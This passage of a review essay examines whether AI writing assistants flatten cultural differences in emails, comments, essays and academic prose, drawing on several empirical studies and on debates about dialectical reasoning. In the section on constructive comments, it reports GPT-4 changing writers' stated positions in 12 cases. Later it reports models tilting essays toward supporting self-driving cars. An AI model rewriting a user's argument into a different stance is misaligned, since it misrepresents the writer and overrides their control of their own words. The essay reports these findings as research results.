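Japan is a better place than India to test the older claims about rhetoric, because so much of the research on indirectness comes from there. Participants can also write in their first language. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Japanese employees writing in Japanese and 89 American employees writing in English. Each person wrote three emails to an imaginary boss: one asking a favor, one disagreeing with a plan and one refusing extra work.

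Everyone wrote the first email alone. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a complete draft, then edit it or start over. One draft was "low-context" and the other "high-context", terms from the anthropologist Edward Hall. In a low-context culture people put their meaning into words, and in a high-context culture they leave more of it to the situation and the relationship.

The researchers counted signs of high-context style per 100 words, including hedges, apologies, thanks, polite forms such as "would it be possible to", and phrases that leave the decision to the boss. Without a draft, the Japanese used significantly more of them than the Americans, mainly apologies, polite requests and intensifiers such as "sincerely". This shows a current difference between the countries on the same task, with each group using its own language.

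The drafts changed the emails as follows:

| Draft | Change among Japanese | Change among Americans | Change in the Japanese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-context | −3.70 | −0.53 | −3.17 |
| High-context | +0.23 | +4.90 | −4.67 |

Sakai and colleagues emphasize that each group changed most when the draft clashed with its own habits. The last column, which they did not calculate but which follows from their figures, is more relevant to convergence. When both groups received the same draft, the gap between the Japanese and the Americans shrank by several markers per 100 words, whichever draft it was.

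The larger shifts may have occurred simply because people sent most of what they received. On average, at least 87% of the words in a finished email came from the draft, in both countries and with both drafts. If two people submit nearly the same text, the one whose own style was further from it will have changed more, even if both are equally easy to influence. The researchers instead interpret the larger shifts as a sign that mismatched drafts are more disruptive.

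The statistical model leads to the same conclusion. Among people in the same country with the same kind of draft, each additional marker in the unassisted email was associated with a change 0.93 markers lower. Two people whose unassisted emails differed by ten markers would end up less than one marker apart. Some of this narrowing would happen without AI, because the unassisted email was about a different situation and people's style varies from email to email. Still, little of each writer's personal style seems to remain in the assisted emails.

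This experiment fixes several weaknesses of the Indian one. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, compared each person with themselves, and used a statistical model that accounts for repeated measurements of the same people. They also adjusted for reliance on the draft, which was slightly higher among Americans, so greater reliance by Japanese participants can't explain the results. Finally, they varied the assistant's style. Americans who received a Japanese-style draft moved a long way toward Japanese style, so the influence seems to work in both directions, and which way it goes depends on the assistant's default style.

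Assistants' default drafts are less extreme than the ones these participants read. The researchers generated 54 trial drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and chose the situations and drafts with the greatest contrast. All the low-context drafts came from English prompts, so the Japanese participants read translations of them. A request typed in Japanese would produce a draft closer to Japanese habits, since Japanese prompts produced an average of 10.48 markers per 100 words and English prompts 7.75. For GPT-5.5, the averages were closer, at 8.08 and 6.57. An assistant that adapts to the language of the prompt preserves some of the gap between countries, and some models evidently preserve more of it than others.

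The sample also leaves out many Americans, because the analysis covers only people who asked for both drafts. Nearly all the Japanese did (86 of 89), but only 89 of 139 Americans did. Some of those left out said that writing their own email felt more genuine. Drafts would therefore change American emails less across a whole workforce than the table suggests. This would matter most if the assistant wrote in a Japanese style by default. With an ordinary low-context default, American emails would change little anyway, and most of the convergence would come from changes in Japanese emails.

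The measure is open to question because a single bilingual coder counted the markers, using English translations of the Japanese emails. Two of the high-context drafts open with "Thank you for your hard work", a translation of a routine Japanese greeting. The greeting may mean little more than "hello" to a Japanese boss, but the translation sounds like gratitude in English. Some of the difference between the countries, and some of the American shift, may therefore come from stock phrases that carry different weight in each language.

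Disagreeing with a boss is closer to argument than praising biryani, but the experiment's two drafts for each task put the argument in almost the same order. Both drafts of the disagreement raise a concern, explain the danger of changing methods halfway through a project, and then propose or request an alternative. Both drafts of the favor request leave before giving the reason. Kong's comparison of business letters from Hong Kong found that Chinese ones tended to give the reason first. If Japanese writers share this habit, even the "high-context" draft would have gone against it. The researchers recorded only how politely and indirectly people wrote, so nobody knows whether the draft changed the order Japanese writers used.

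Participants noticed the mismatch to some extent. When asked which draft felt more natural, 49% of the Japanese chose the one in their own culture's style and 19% chose the other. Americans had a weaker preference, with 30% choosing their own culture's style, 22% choosing the other, and 40% finding the two equally natural. None of the participants was writing to a real boss, and people whose jobs depended on the reply might edit more.

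### Balanced comments and the idea of a Western argument

To test whether assistants pull people toward Western argument, researchers need to define it. Psychologists have often associated the West with "logical" argument, in which a writer takes a side and supports it step by step, and Asia with "dialectical" argument, in which a writer weighs opposing views and looks for a middle way. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025) used this distinction to study Indians and Americans who read hostile Reddit threads about Islam and homosexuality.

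GPT-4 first wrote comments of both kinds, and paid readers confirmed which was which. The researchers then showed people pairs of comments that took the same position, one logical and one dialectical, and asked which was more constructive. They put the same question to GPT-4:

| Who chose | Share of choices that favored the dialectical comment |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% |
| Americans | 73% |
| Indians | 65% |

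GPT-4 showed the same preference as people, but more strongly. When explaining its choices, it cited balance and politeness more often than people did, and logic and facts less often. This emphasis resembles the even-handed answers that models gave to Kim and colleagues' debate questions.

These results make it harder to claim that assistants pull writers toward Western argument. GPT-4 favored the dialectical style, which is the less Western one by the psychologists' distinction, so an assistant with the same tendency would nudge Americans away from the form their culture supposedly prefers. The Americans did not prefer that form either. They chose the dialectical comment at least as often as the Indians did, and with about 50 people in each group, the eight-point difference could be chance. Some of what looks like a cultural pull may just be a model's tendency toward balance, which is not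 clearly tied to any one country.

This evidence is limited because people can admire a balanced comment and still write a one-sided one, and because the word "constructive" itself encourages people to reward balance. When a separate group of participants asked GPT-4 for help with their own comments, they chose the instruction to use logic and facts about twice as often as the one to balance opposing views (23% and 12% of choices).

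That group consisted of 103 Indians and Americans, who wrote 206 comments, about half of them with GPT-4's help. Shahid and colleagues compared the two nationalities on length, readability, politeness, and the frequency of connectives, reasoning verbs and similar features, and found no significant differences with or without the assistant. On these measures, then, the assistant had no gap to close. But the researchers did not label people's own comments as logical or dialectical, and connectives are a poor guide to that because a word like "therefore" can introduce either a compromise or a verdict.

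The study could not test whether the assistant made Indians' and Americans' comments more alike, because the researchers gave each country different threads, chosen to suit it. Any difference or similarity between the countries' comments could have come from the subject rather than nationality. Among people who took the same position on the same thread, the researchers found no sign of homogenization. Similarity in meaning was 0.41 without the assistant and 0.42 with it, and assisted comments had a more varied vocabulary.

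This differs considerably from the result for the Indian and American texts about food and festivals, and two features of the design may explain why. People had to write at least 20 words of their own before GPT-4 could rewrite anything, so they began with their own opinions, which the researchers suggest protected variety. The instructions to GPT-4 also included each writer's nationality and position, which ordinary editors don't provide, and this may have kept it from giving everyone the same answer.

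Even when people wrote first, GPT-4 changed what they had argued in 12 cases. An Indian participant who wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage received a version in favor of legalizing it. A measure of overall similarity would hardly detect such a change, since both versions discuss the same subject in much the same words.

### Chinese students' essays and "pragmatic flattening"

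Liu and Zhu studied argumentative essays, but the students who wrote them did not use the models themselves. The study took 106 essays in English by students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, on whether college students should have part-time jobs and whether to ban smoking in public places. Four models, two American and two Chinese, polished every essay, which produced 424 revised versions.

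The hard data consist of averages and standard deviations for four kinds of marker. These are the averages per 1,000 words:

| Marker | Students | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen-2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.97 | 7.88 | 3.98 | 8.68 | 6.50 |
| Boosters | 9.26 | 7.21 | 4.91 | 8.59 | 7.36 |
| "We", "you" and similar | 17.16 | 1.92 | 4.55 | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Questions | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

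The loss of "we" and "you" is large and consistent across the four models. Questions also became rarer with all four. Hedges followed no common pattern, since Gemini removed half of them while DeepSeek added a few. The term "pragmatic flattening", meaning the removal of a writer's ways of being polite and addressing the reader, describes the loss of "we" and "you" well, but the other rows less well or not at all.

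Much of what Liu and Zhu conclude goes beyond the table. They argue that the models erased the regional differences between mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they give no figures by region. As evidence, they say the standard deviations were "drastically compressed" for every marker and every model, but some hardly changed. For boosters, the standard deviation was 7.26 among the students and 7.08 after DeepSeek's revisions. For "we" and "you", it fell from 22.86 to between 3.16 and 8.10, but mostly because the words became rare. Relative to the average, it grew with three of the four models.

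Liu and Zhu also describe the result as an Anglo-American norm. But they explicitly asked the models for "elite American/British academic discourse", so a shift toward that norm would mainly show that the models followed the prompt. They acknowledge this and recommend that later studies use a neutral prompt. They defend their wording as typical of what insecure students request, which is plausible, but they offer no data on it.

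It is unclear whether the essays moved toward American or British writing, because the study has no essays by native speakers. Jiang and Hyland's figures give some reason to doubt that they did. Their British students used questions more often than the Chinese students did, and ChatGPT used almost none. The two studies counted somewhat different things on different topics, but in their use of questions, the polished Chinese essays seem to have moved away from British students' writing as well. The two Chinese models also changed the essays in much the same way as the American ones, which suggests that the changes reflect language models in general, or the formal academic style that the prompt requested, more than the writing of any one country.

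Besides the counts, the study includes two excerpts. One student began an essay with "Should smoking be banned at all the restaurants?" and GPT-4o turned this into a statement that the question had caused debate. Liu and Zhu interpret the student's opening as a high-context strategy that invites the reader in. It also nearly copies the assigned topic, and students in many countries open exam essays that way.

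### Other countries and languages

Experiments elsewhere are scarce, and the existing ones address related questions. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared native and non-native writers of English who worked alone, got ideas from an AI, or had an AI refine their text. Getting ideas from the AI made the texts less varied as a group. The assistant's effect did not differ reliably between native and non-native writers, which is some evidence against the idea that AI is especially likely to homogenize the writing of people working in a second language.

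Some of the non-native writers consulted the AI in their own language and then wrote in English. Their texts tended to be more varied than those of people who consulted it in English, though the researchers call this result "directional rather than definitive". They suggest that people who think in their first language can draw on its metaphors and associations before translating. If this result holds up, an assistant's effect on bilingual writers depends partly on which language they prompt it in, just as the prompt language changed how polite the email drafts were.

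*Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on persuasion in English and Spanish, in which people were asked to write advertisements with an AI that could draft text for them. Those who had first used the AI in Spanish were then less likely to use it in English, although the English version was unchanged. People who began in English later used the Spanish version more. The researchers measured how much people relied on the AI, not whether advertisements in the two languages became more alike. Still, the result complicates comparisons of how much writers in different countries use an assistant, because a bilingual writer's willingness to use one in English may depend on how well it worked for them in another language.

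## Whether traces of language and culture are fading from published writing

Most studies of published writing compare papers, stories and news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because researchers can't decide who uses an assistant as they would in an experiment. Other changes over the same years can therefore look like effects of AI. The advantage of published texts is that people wrote them for their own purposes, and some collections go back decades.

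### Guessing a first language from an abstract

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a classifier could still tell Indian writers from American ones. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, from April 2026, applies the same idea to research papers. The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, to guess the authors' first language from a paper's title and abstract. The training set had 1,600 preprints, 200 for each of eight groups. The test set had 1,200 computational linguistics papers, 50 from each group in each of three periods.

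The researchers inferred authors' first languages from their names and institutions instead of asking them. A language model guessed two likely countries of origin from each author's name, and the researchers kept the author only if one of the two matched the country of their institution. A paper's first, second and last authors also had to share a country, so "Japanese" means a team with Japanese names at Japanese institutions. This is a sensible proxy for first language, but it leaves out international teams, whose writing may have changed differently.

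Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The Qwen3 classifier was right for 72.8% of papers from 2015 or earlier, 65.0% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Over the same periods, Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 62.8% and then to 59.0%. Only the drop between the first two periods, before ChatGPT, was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that academic English was already becoming more uniform, with the largest shift around 2016, when Google released its neural translation system. They also conclude that language models have amplified the trend.

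The timing of the decline is less certain than this suggests. With only 400 papers in each period, the change between the last two periods has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the later fall could have been as large as the earlier one, or there could have been none. Because the first period combines every paper up to 2015, the decline may also have begun long before neural translation.

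The groups also differed a great deal. The table gives the Qwen3 classifier's F1 score for each, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a group's papers and rarely assigns other papers to that group:

| Group | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| British English | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| German | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
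| Italian | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Korean | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Chinese papers remained easy to recognize. The researchers suggest that Chinese scientists may use Chinese models, which could normalize English differently, but they have no data on which tools anyone used.

The Korean score fell in the latest period because the classifier labeled 57 papers by other groups as Korean. It also recognized 49 of the 50 Korean papers, more than in either earlier period. It labeled 191 of the 400 papers "Korean" or "American", although those two groups had written only 100. A pull toward American English could explain the extra American labels but not the Korean ones. Perhaps the Korean papers in the training set were more recent than the others, so the classifier learned to treat a recent style as Korean. This is conjecture, but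 the researchers found so few early Korean papers for their test set that they had to duplicate some. If it is right, part of the fall in accuracy came from the classifier and not from any loss of first-language traces.

Subject matter could also have affected the results. Computational linguists often study their own language and may name it in the title. If Japanese linguists switched from Japanese text to English benchmarks, their papers would become harder to identify as Japanese even if their writing style stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that topics shifted between periods.

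Their rewriting test avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same abstract. Three models revised abstracts from every period, using prompts that ranged from proofreading to raising the text to the standard of a high-quality publication. No model classified text that it had rewritten. The average F1 score fell by 0.15 to 0.35, more than it had fallen over all three periods. The researchers call this an upper bound on current practice, since a model rewrote every abstract in full, while real authors use AI selectively or not at all. The test may also overstate how much information disappeared, because the researchers did not retrain the classifiers on rewritten abstracts.

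### Corrected English and lost arguments

Suppose the writer of the bread-shop letter about Market Street grew up with a language that has no articles, and began, "Last June burst pipe shut Market Street to cars for Saturday." An assistant that inserts the missing "a" before "burst" and "Saturday" removes a clue to the writer's first language, but the letter still opens with the pipe and ends with the proposal. An assistant could instead move the proposal to the top without adding the articles. A classifier might then still identify the writer's first language, even though the order of the argument has been reversed.

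Researchers developed methods for guessing a writer's first language mainly on learners' essays, where mistakes are the best clues. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* argues, citing Kaplan, that the clues in fluent papers are subtler preferences. But to see what had changed, it examines nine features, including articles, passives, subordinate clauses and sentence length, selected with the help of a handbook on learners' typical errors. Linguists normally treat only one of the nine, hedging, as rhetoric, and none measures which claims an abstract makes or in what order. Abstracts also leave little room for differences in order, because many follow a fixed sequence from background to conclusion.

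Other research supports the idea that much of the change is better English. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) found that preprints by authors from English-speaking countries used to have a richer vocabulary and more closely connected sentences than other preprints. These gaps narrowed noticeably after ChatGPT's release, which the researchers interpret as an improvement in skill that lowers language barriers.

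*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) covers 5.6 million papers published from 2021 to 2024 by authors in non-English-speaking countries. Papers written with generative AI were closer to a benchmark of American scientific writing than papers written without it. The association was strongest for teams from countries whose languages are furthest from English, and in lower-impact journals. This pattern would fit AI correcting problems that an editor would otherwise have fixed or rejected the paper over. The results also fit the Westernization view, but the comparison can't show whether American scientists were moving toward the same style.

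But error correction can't explain everything. If it were the only cause, East Asian authors would have started to use as many articles as Europeans. Instead, French, German and Italian authors' use of articles fell sharply in the latest period, toward the low rate once typical of East Asian authors. British authors' style also changed, though they had no second-language errors to correct. The researchers interpret the drop as movement toward a neutral style that language models tend to produce, not toward native English.

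*How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, the study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found a similar change. Recent papers use "a", "an" and "of" less often because authors pack more into each noun phrase. For example, "adaptation of the user interface" becomes "user interface adaptation". Both versions are correct, so this is a real change of style, but authors can make it throughout a paper without changing the order of the argument.

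### AI's favorite words in 34 languages

Assistants might also push different languages in the same direction. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for signs of this in online news. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and had GPT-4.1-mini complete each one from its first half. A word's score compares the first twelve words of the model's endings with those of the real endings:

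score = ln[(model endings with the word + ½) / (real endings with the word + ½)]

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the real ones. Its score of 5.75 means the model used it about 314 times as often. Adding a half to each count prevents division by zero for words such as "additionally", which appeared in 421 of the model's endings and none of the real ones.

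Juzek then counted each language's 20 highest-scoring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in actual news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%. Words used equally often by the model and by people became 4.5% less common. The largest rises were in Romanian (89%), German (71%) and Czech (50%), while the rise in English was 26%. The largest falls were in Persian (33%), Japanese (30%) and Korean (22%).

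These percentages describe rare words. "Emphasize", for example, rose from about 18 to 26 uses per million words of English news, a change ordinary readers would not notice.

The lists have a lot in common. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" scored high in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. This overlap shows that the model has similar habits in different languages. It doesn't show that newspapers in those languages became more alike, as Juzek explicitly says. A shared rise can even widen a gap. If German newspapers used such a verb 40 times per million words and Romanian ones 20 times, and both rates rose by half, the gap would grow from 20 to 30. The actual changes ranged from a fall of a third to a rise of nearly nine-tenths, so it is far from clear that the languages moved closer together even in these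 words.

The study measures only wording. Its news collection consists of sentences in shuffled order, so nobody could reconstruct an argument from it. The mix of news sites also changed from year to year, and Juzek lacked the information about individual sites needed to correct for this. Pandemic news dominated the starting years, 2020 and 2021, so a word such as "captivated", which rose by 71% in English, may have risen partly because concerts and theater returned. The longer series, which covers ten languages and goes back to 2012, is more persuasive. It shows that words for emphasis, importance and care rose slowly, if at all, until 2022 and then much faster.

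AI models also differ in which words they favor. Rankings from GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku correlated closely, at 0.85, but the correlation with Gemini was only 0.46. If people in one country switched to another company's assistant, their vocabulary might change somewhat differently.

### Richer vocabularies and a narrower spread

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of diversity in published writing. Sourati also led the perspective paper that argued that language models make everyone's writing more alike. The study covers about 318,000 stories from a Reddit forum, 380,000 articles from an American network of local news sites, and 80,000 abstracts of computer science preprints, starting in 2018.

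The study scored each text on five features. Four measure vocabulary, including the share of distinct words, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically related words. The study then calculated how much the scores varied among texts from the same month. This can show whether writers have become more alike in the complexity of their language, but not whether they argue more alike.

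The spread narrowed after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, though in different ways:

- Among the abstracts, it had been narrowing since at least 2018, and the decline became nearly three times as steep.
- Among the Reddit stories, there was no clear earlier trend, and the decline began after the release.
- Among the news articles, the spread dropped abruptly at the release and then declined slightly. An abrupt drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, since few local reporters can have adopted it within weeks.

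The team also used a detector to estimate how many of each month's texts AI had written. Earlier levels of AI use helped predict the later spread among the abstracts and the stories, but not among the news articles. The result for the Reddit stories is weaker than it looks, because the test estimated 41 quantities from only 62 months of data. The stories may also have become more alike mainly because some people posted stories written entirely by AI. Repeating the calculation without the flagged stories would help show whether everyone else's writing had changed.

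In a separate experiment, three models rewrote 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. The spread fell by about a fifth to a half in most combinations of model and prompt. However, the abstracts became more varied when Llama 3 corrected their grammar, although this increase was not significant in the main test.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, which analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026, seems to contradict this research. Vocabulary became more varied, with one standard measure rising 18.9% from the 2021–2023 papers to the 2024–2026 papers. The paper presents this as evidence against the claim that language models shrink linguistic diversity.

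The two results are compatible, however, because this measure describes variety within each paper, while Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. Suppose one author uses 60 different words in every hundred and another uses 40. If both later use 65, each has a more varied vocabulary, but the two are more alike. In the collections that Sourati and colleagues studied, average scores likewise rose as the spread narrowed. Some of the lost diversity may therefore come from plainer writers catching up, much as weak student essays caught up in cohesion after AI revision.

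The CHI study has one direct measure of similarity between papers. The researchers repeatedly drew 25 papers from the same year and calculated the share of four-word phrases that occurred in more than one of them. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% in the decade before 2021, rose to 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. If assistants had caused the rise, 2026 should have had one of the highest shares.

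The study's other measures concern style. Hedges barely changed in 44 years, from 98 per 10,000 words in 1982 to 100 in 2026. Authors' references to themselves, such as "we", doubled to 176 by 2023 and then fell to 142. This fall resembles the impersonal style of ChatGPT's essays, but the steady rate of hedging doesn't fit ChatGPT's style, since it hedged far less than British students did. The researchers counted words from fixed lists and did not label the role of any paragraph, so their counts can't show whether papers now state their claims earlier. They also did not record authors' countries or first languages.

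### Newcomers, editors and imitation

Some of the changes at CHI began too early for ChatGPT to have caused them. Words started to get longer around 2021 or 2022, and shared phrases became more common in 2021, in papers submitted in September 2020. The first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT appeared in 2024. The changes then accelerated, and the researchers conclude that AI sped up an existing drift. That is plausible, but the conference also replaced its page limits with a word limit in 2021 and grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026. Newcomers may write differently from established authors with or without AI. The researchers did not follow the same people over time, which would separate the effect of AI from the effect of newcomers.

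Editing also complicates the comparison, because copy editors who correct articles and standardize phrasing remove many of the same traces as an AI assistant. AI should therefore make the least difference where editing was already heavy. This could explain why *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* found the strongest association in lower-impact journals. Sourati and colleagues similarly suggest that newsroom standards may have limited the effect on local news, although they chose local news sites partly because those sites regulate their articles less than larger outlets do.

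People may also pick up AI's phrasing and use it when writing without an assistant. Yakura and colleagues, cited in the CHI paper, found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in unscripted academic talk on podcasts. Such imitation is still an effect of AI, but studies that compare assisted and unassisted papers miss it because the unassisted papers have changed too. A detector that looks for predictable wording, like the one Sourati and colleagues used, might also mistake a good imitator's writing for AI output.

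Such habits can fade, whether they come from use or imitation. At CHI, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then back to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23. The researchers think that newer models stopped producing some of the notorious words. Vocabulary that has become more alike can therefore diverge again within two years when a company changes its model, whereas the ways of organizing an argument that Kaplan and Hinds described are supposed to come from years of schooling.

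## Whether more similar texts mean fewer ways of reasoning

Researchers who find that assisted texts look alike often go on to warn that people will start to think alike. That warning combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Texts contain fewer styles of reasoning.** If nearly every letter about Market Street now opens with the proposal and lists general benefits, counting letters is enough to show it.
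- **Tools offer fewer styles.** To test this, a researcher has to ask an assistant for something other than its default, such as a letter that builds from one Saturday to a tentative proposal, and find out whether readers who know that kind of letter accept the result.
- **People can use fewer styles.** To test this, a researcher has to take the assistant away and see whether people who have relied on it for months can still write both kinds of letter.

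Texts can become more similar without people having fewer ways of reasoning. An assistant could offer a full range of styles while its users accept only the default, and people in a town whose published letters are all alike might still argue in many different ways over dinner.

### Two ways of handling a contradiction

Claims about how cultures reason often go back to Peng and Nisbett's 1999 paper *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, which compared how people respond to two statements that seem to conflict. One response is to decide that one statement is right and the other wrong, which Peng and Nisbett call differentiation. Another is to look for some truth in both, which they call dialectical thinking. They traced differentiation to Aristotle's logic, in which a statement is either true or false but not both, and dialectical thinking to Chinese beliefs that the world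 is always changing, that opposites exist together in everything, and that nothing makes sense in isolation.

One of their five experiments involved 102 students at the University of Michigan and 136 at Beijing University. The students read brief reports of research on five topics. In one pair, the first report said that young adults who feel close to their families have more satisfying social relationships, and the second said that children with weaker family ties are generally more mature. The two reports don't strictly contradict each other, which left room for compromise. Some students read only one report from each pair and others read both. Everyone rated how much they believed what they had read, from 1 to 9.

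Americans and Chinese who read only one report from a pair agreed, as groups, on which was more plausible. Americans who read both believed the stronger report more than those who read it alone, and rated the weaker one about the same. Chinese students who read both believed the stronger report less and the weaker one more. Peng and Nisbett point out that both groups made a mistake. Evidence against a claim is no reason to believe it more, and evidence for a stronger claim is no reason to believe a weaker one more.

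In another experiment, 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students wrote what they thought about a conflict of values between mothers and daughters. The students found fault with both sides and looked for a compromise in 72% of the Chinese answers and 26% of the American ones. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) later included such results in a broader theory that East Asians think holistically, attending to the whole situation, while Westerners think analytically, attending to an object and its category.

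### Replications and the case that reasoning is universal

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks humans evolved the ability to reason to persuade others and judge their arguments. If so, people everywhere should notice contradictions and use them against opponents. Peng and Nisbett's results seem to count against this theory, but Mercier (2011) offers another explanation for each result in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*.

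The Chinese students may have sympathized with the mothers because they respected parents, regardless of how they viewed contradiction. In a later study, Japanese participants favored their own position when someone disagreed with them, just as French participants did. To explain the responses to the research reports, Mercier suggests that people who care little about a topic don't examine the arguments closely, so they rate two equally authoritative sources alike. In preliminary work, he and his colleagues varied how interesting the topics were and got Westerners to respond in the "Chinese" way and Chinese participants in the "Western" way.

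Peng and Nisbett also found that Chinese students liked paradoxical proverbs, such as "Too humble is half proud", more than Americans did. Mercier reports that others have found this result hard to replicate, and attributes it to a confound. In another of Peng and Nisbett's experiments, people chose between logical and dialectical arguments about falling objects and the existence of God. On a scale from 0 (always preferring the logical argument) to 4 (always preferring the dialectical one), the Chinese averaged 2.22 and the Americans 1.56. Peng and Nisbett call the differences they found "qualitative", but the Chinese average was close to 2, which indicates no preference.

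Mercier also cites examples from Chinese history. The Mohists, an influential school in the fourth and third centuries BCE, relied heavily on deduction. In a story from the third century BCE, a man boasts that nothing can pierce his shields and that his halberds can pierce anything, until someone asks what happens when he uses one on the other. Chinese monks held formal debates for centuries. Mercier concedes some differences, such as a preference in ancient China for arguing from historical examples.

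There is also evidence that reasoning differs across cultures. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, concludes that many studies have replicated and extended the core finding. That finding is that people differ in how far they see the world as contradictory and changing, and those who see it this way are more often East Asian than Western. PsyPost's *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* describes a meta-analysis of country averages, co-authored by Peng, with similar results. The meta-analysis underrepresents South Asia, so it offers little basis for predicting how the Indians in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment reason.

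The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mercier notes that Ara Norenzayan, one of Nisbett's collaborators, found no differences in logical ability between the groups he studied. So they mostly disagree about how often people use a way of reasoning and what prompts them to use it. If cultures differ in how often people use a way of reasoning, an assistant could make it rarer without making anyone unable to use it.

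### The order of a text and the order of thought

A finished text is a poor record of how its writer reached a conclusion, though Kaplan thought that a paragraph's organization showed a culture's logic at work. The writer of the blunt, deductive Market Street letter may have formed her opinion inductively, after watching the crowd for an hour on the Saturday of the burst pipe, and then put the claim first because newspapers like short letters. The writer of the inductive bread-shop letter may have favored the closure for years and gone looking for a story to support it.

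Mercier describes a historical version of this problem. Scholars concluded from ancient Chinese texts that China had little debate, but its scribes tended to record the results of arguments rather than the arguments themselves. Western scientists do something similar when they turn a long, heated dispute into a straightforward proof.

People also probably change how they write much faster than how they think. The Japanese students in Kobayashi's study who wrote more like Americans after moving to the United States had probably just learned what American teachers wanted. An assistant that moves a claim to the top may likewise change only how the argument is presented.

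The same caution applies to the psychologists' evidence. The answers about mothers and daughters are also texts, so a student who privately blames the mother might still write a balanced answer out of politeness. Belief ratings don't rely on written answers, though politeness can affect them too.

However, people sometimes work out their reasoning as they write. A writer who has to connect a burst pipe to a traffic proposal must work out how one leads to the other, and may find a weak step or change her mind. Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study described losing their train of thought while they judged the assistant's sentences. An assistant that supplies the next step may therefore affect the writer's reasoning in a way that rearranging a finished letter does not. Researchers could not tell from the order of claims in the final text which kind of help the writer had received.

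### Neutral essays and missing anecdotes

In work published in March 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues measured things closer to reasoning than word counts. Their experiment on money and happiness can't show differences between cultures, because all 100 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. The researchers gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of these became heavy users, which roughly meant that the model generated at least 40% of their text.

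GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative difference, so the proportions could be, for example, 17% and 10%, or 68% and 40%. If the significance test compared simple proportions, its result implies that a little over 70% of heavy users' essays were neutral, compared with a little over 40% in the control group.

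The heavy users chose how much to use the model, which weakens the case that it caused the rise in neutral essays. People with no firm opinion about money may be quicker to let a chatbot write the essay. The random assignment makes it possible to check this, because the 55 people with access should have held about the same mix of opinions as the 45 without it. If undecided people had simply ended up among the heavy users, the other 28 people with access would have written fewer neutral essays than the control group.

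A fair test of the assistant's effect would compare everyone who had access to it with everyone who did not. If the other 28 people were as neutral as the control group, the difference would be about 15 percentage points, which a study of 100 people couldn't reliably distinguish from chance.

People writing alone also argued more from personal experience, while heavy AI users relied more on statistics and expert opinion and used about half as many pronouns. The paper is inconsistent about whether the data on argument types come from this experiment or from a set of older student essays. They probably come from the experiment, because the comparison includes light AI users, who were only in the experiment.

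Heavy users' essays moved toward finding some truth on both sides, which would count as dialectical by Peng and Nisbett's definition and so closer to the Chinese pattern. They also moved toward statistics and explicit logic, which looks more like the analytic style Peng and Nisbett attribute to the West. These results don't fit a simple division between Eastern and Western reasoning, and are easier to explain as the model's usual way of writing than as a move toward either culture.

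The 86 older essays on self-driving cars avoid self-selection because models revised all of them, and the students' own revisions provide a comparison. After a general request, the models' versions had 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns than the drafts. When the students revised their own work, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. The models also tended to shift essays toward supporting self-driving cars, so their revisions don't always make essays more neutral.

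Two details of the design make the models appear to change essays more than they may in ordinary use. The prompt for what the paper calls "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites a complete rewrite. For grammar corrections, the researchers usually highlighted results in which the model had also received the expert's feedback, which covered claims and evidence. For the two models with comparable figures, grammar requests without that feedback moved the embeddings only about a third as far. The prediction that corrections change writing less than drafting does is therefore better supported than the headline finding suggests.

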